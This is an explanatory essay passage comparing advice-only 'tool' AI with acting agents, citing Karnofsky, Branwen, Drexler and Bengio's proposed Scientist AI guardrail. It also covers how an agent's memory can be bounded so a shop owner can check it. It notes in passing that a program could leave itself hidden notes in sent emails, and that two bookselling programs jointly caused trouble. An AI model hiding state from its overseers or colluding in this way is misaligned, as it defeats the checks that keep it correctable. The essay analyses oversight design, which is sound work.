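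Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for systems that only give advice in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but doesn't drive the car. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives. If the bread program only gave advice and suggested ordering no bread to minimize leftovers, the owner would ignore it.

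Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will tend to lose to agents. One reason is that a system that has to wait for a person can't compete where decisions are frequent or urgent. The other is that acting helps a system learn, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. The shop's program could vary its orders to learn how customers respond to a fuller shelf, while a program that only gives advice could learn this only if the owner tried something different.

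Branwen's argument about speed has held up well. Claude Code asks for approval by default, which makes it something like a tool, but users increasingly turn these requests off as they gain experience. The argument is weaker where decisions are rare and mistakes are serious. For example, the owner orders bread once a day, and reading a suggestion takes her ten seconds. Competition also doesn't force anyone to automate a decision that the law requires a person to make.

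Eric Drexler offered a compromise in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected people to get very advanced abilities from many separate services, each limited in its task, resources and time. One service might translate a document, and another might design a new service. In his view, nobody needs to combine them into a single agent with long-term goals of its own. For the shop, one service could forecast demand and another could compare bakeries, and each would end after delivering its result. This makes each part easier to test. But the two booksellers' programs were also simple services with limited tasks, and testing them separately would not have revealed what they did together.

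*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no lasting goals. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. Besides helping with research, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This could fill a gap in Gu and Zhu's scheme, which doesn't judge the contents of an action. But the guardrail would need reliable estimates for situations nobody has seen before, which are the hardest to test.

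Answers can also change the world, as the shop's posted forecasts did. A system without goals has no reason to exploit this on purpose, but developers who keep only its most accurate versions could still end up selecting ones whose answers push events toward what they predict.

### Putting the memory back

A programmer can easily turn a tool into an agent by writing code that carries out the action the tool recommends and then queries the tool for the next one. Memory is just as easy to restore, because a short program can save a language model's notes and include them in the next prompt. Each call then works like one round of a persistent Turing machine, with the notes in place of the work tape. The system keeps information between calls even though the model is still stateless. Most current agents work this way, so a developer's statement that a model is stateless is little evidence that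 an agent built on it is stateless too.

Limiting the notes can still make the program easier to check. If it may save only one number, last night's stock, from 0 to 40, there are 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations of input and memory. As long as the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the owner could check its order for each combination in advance. If it may save 100 characters of free text, using only letters and spaces, there are more than 10¹⁴³ possible notes, far too many to check. A small, fixed memory therefore restores much of the predictability of one-off computation, but the program loses most of what it could have learned.

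The owner would also have to look for memory in other places. If the program can read the emails it sent to the baker last month, it can leave itself notes there or learn from them what it was doing.
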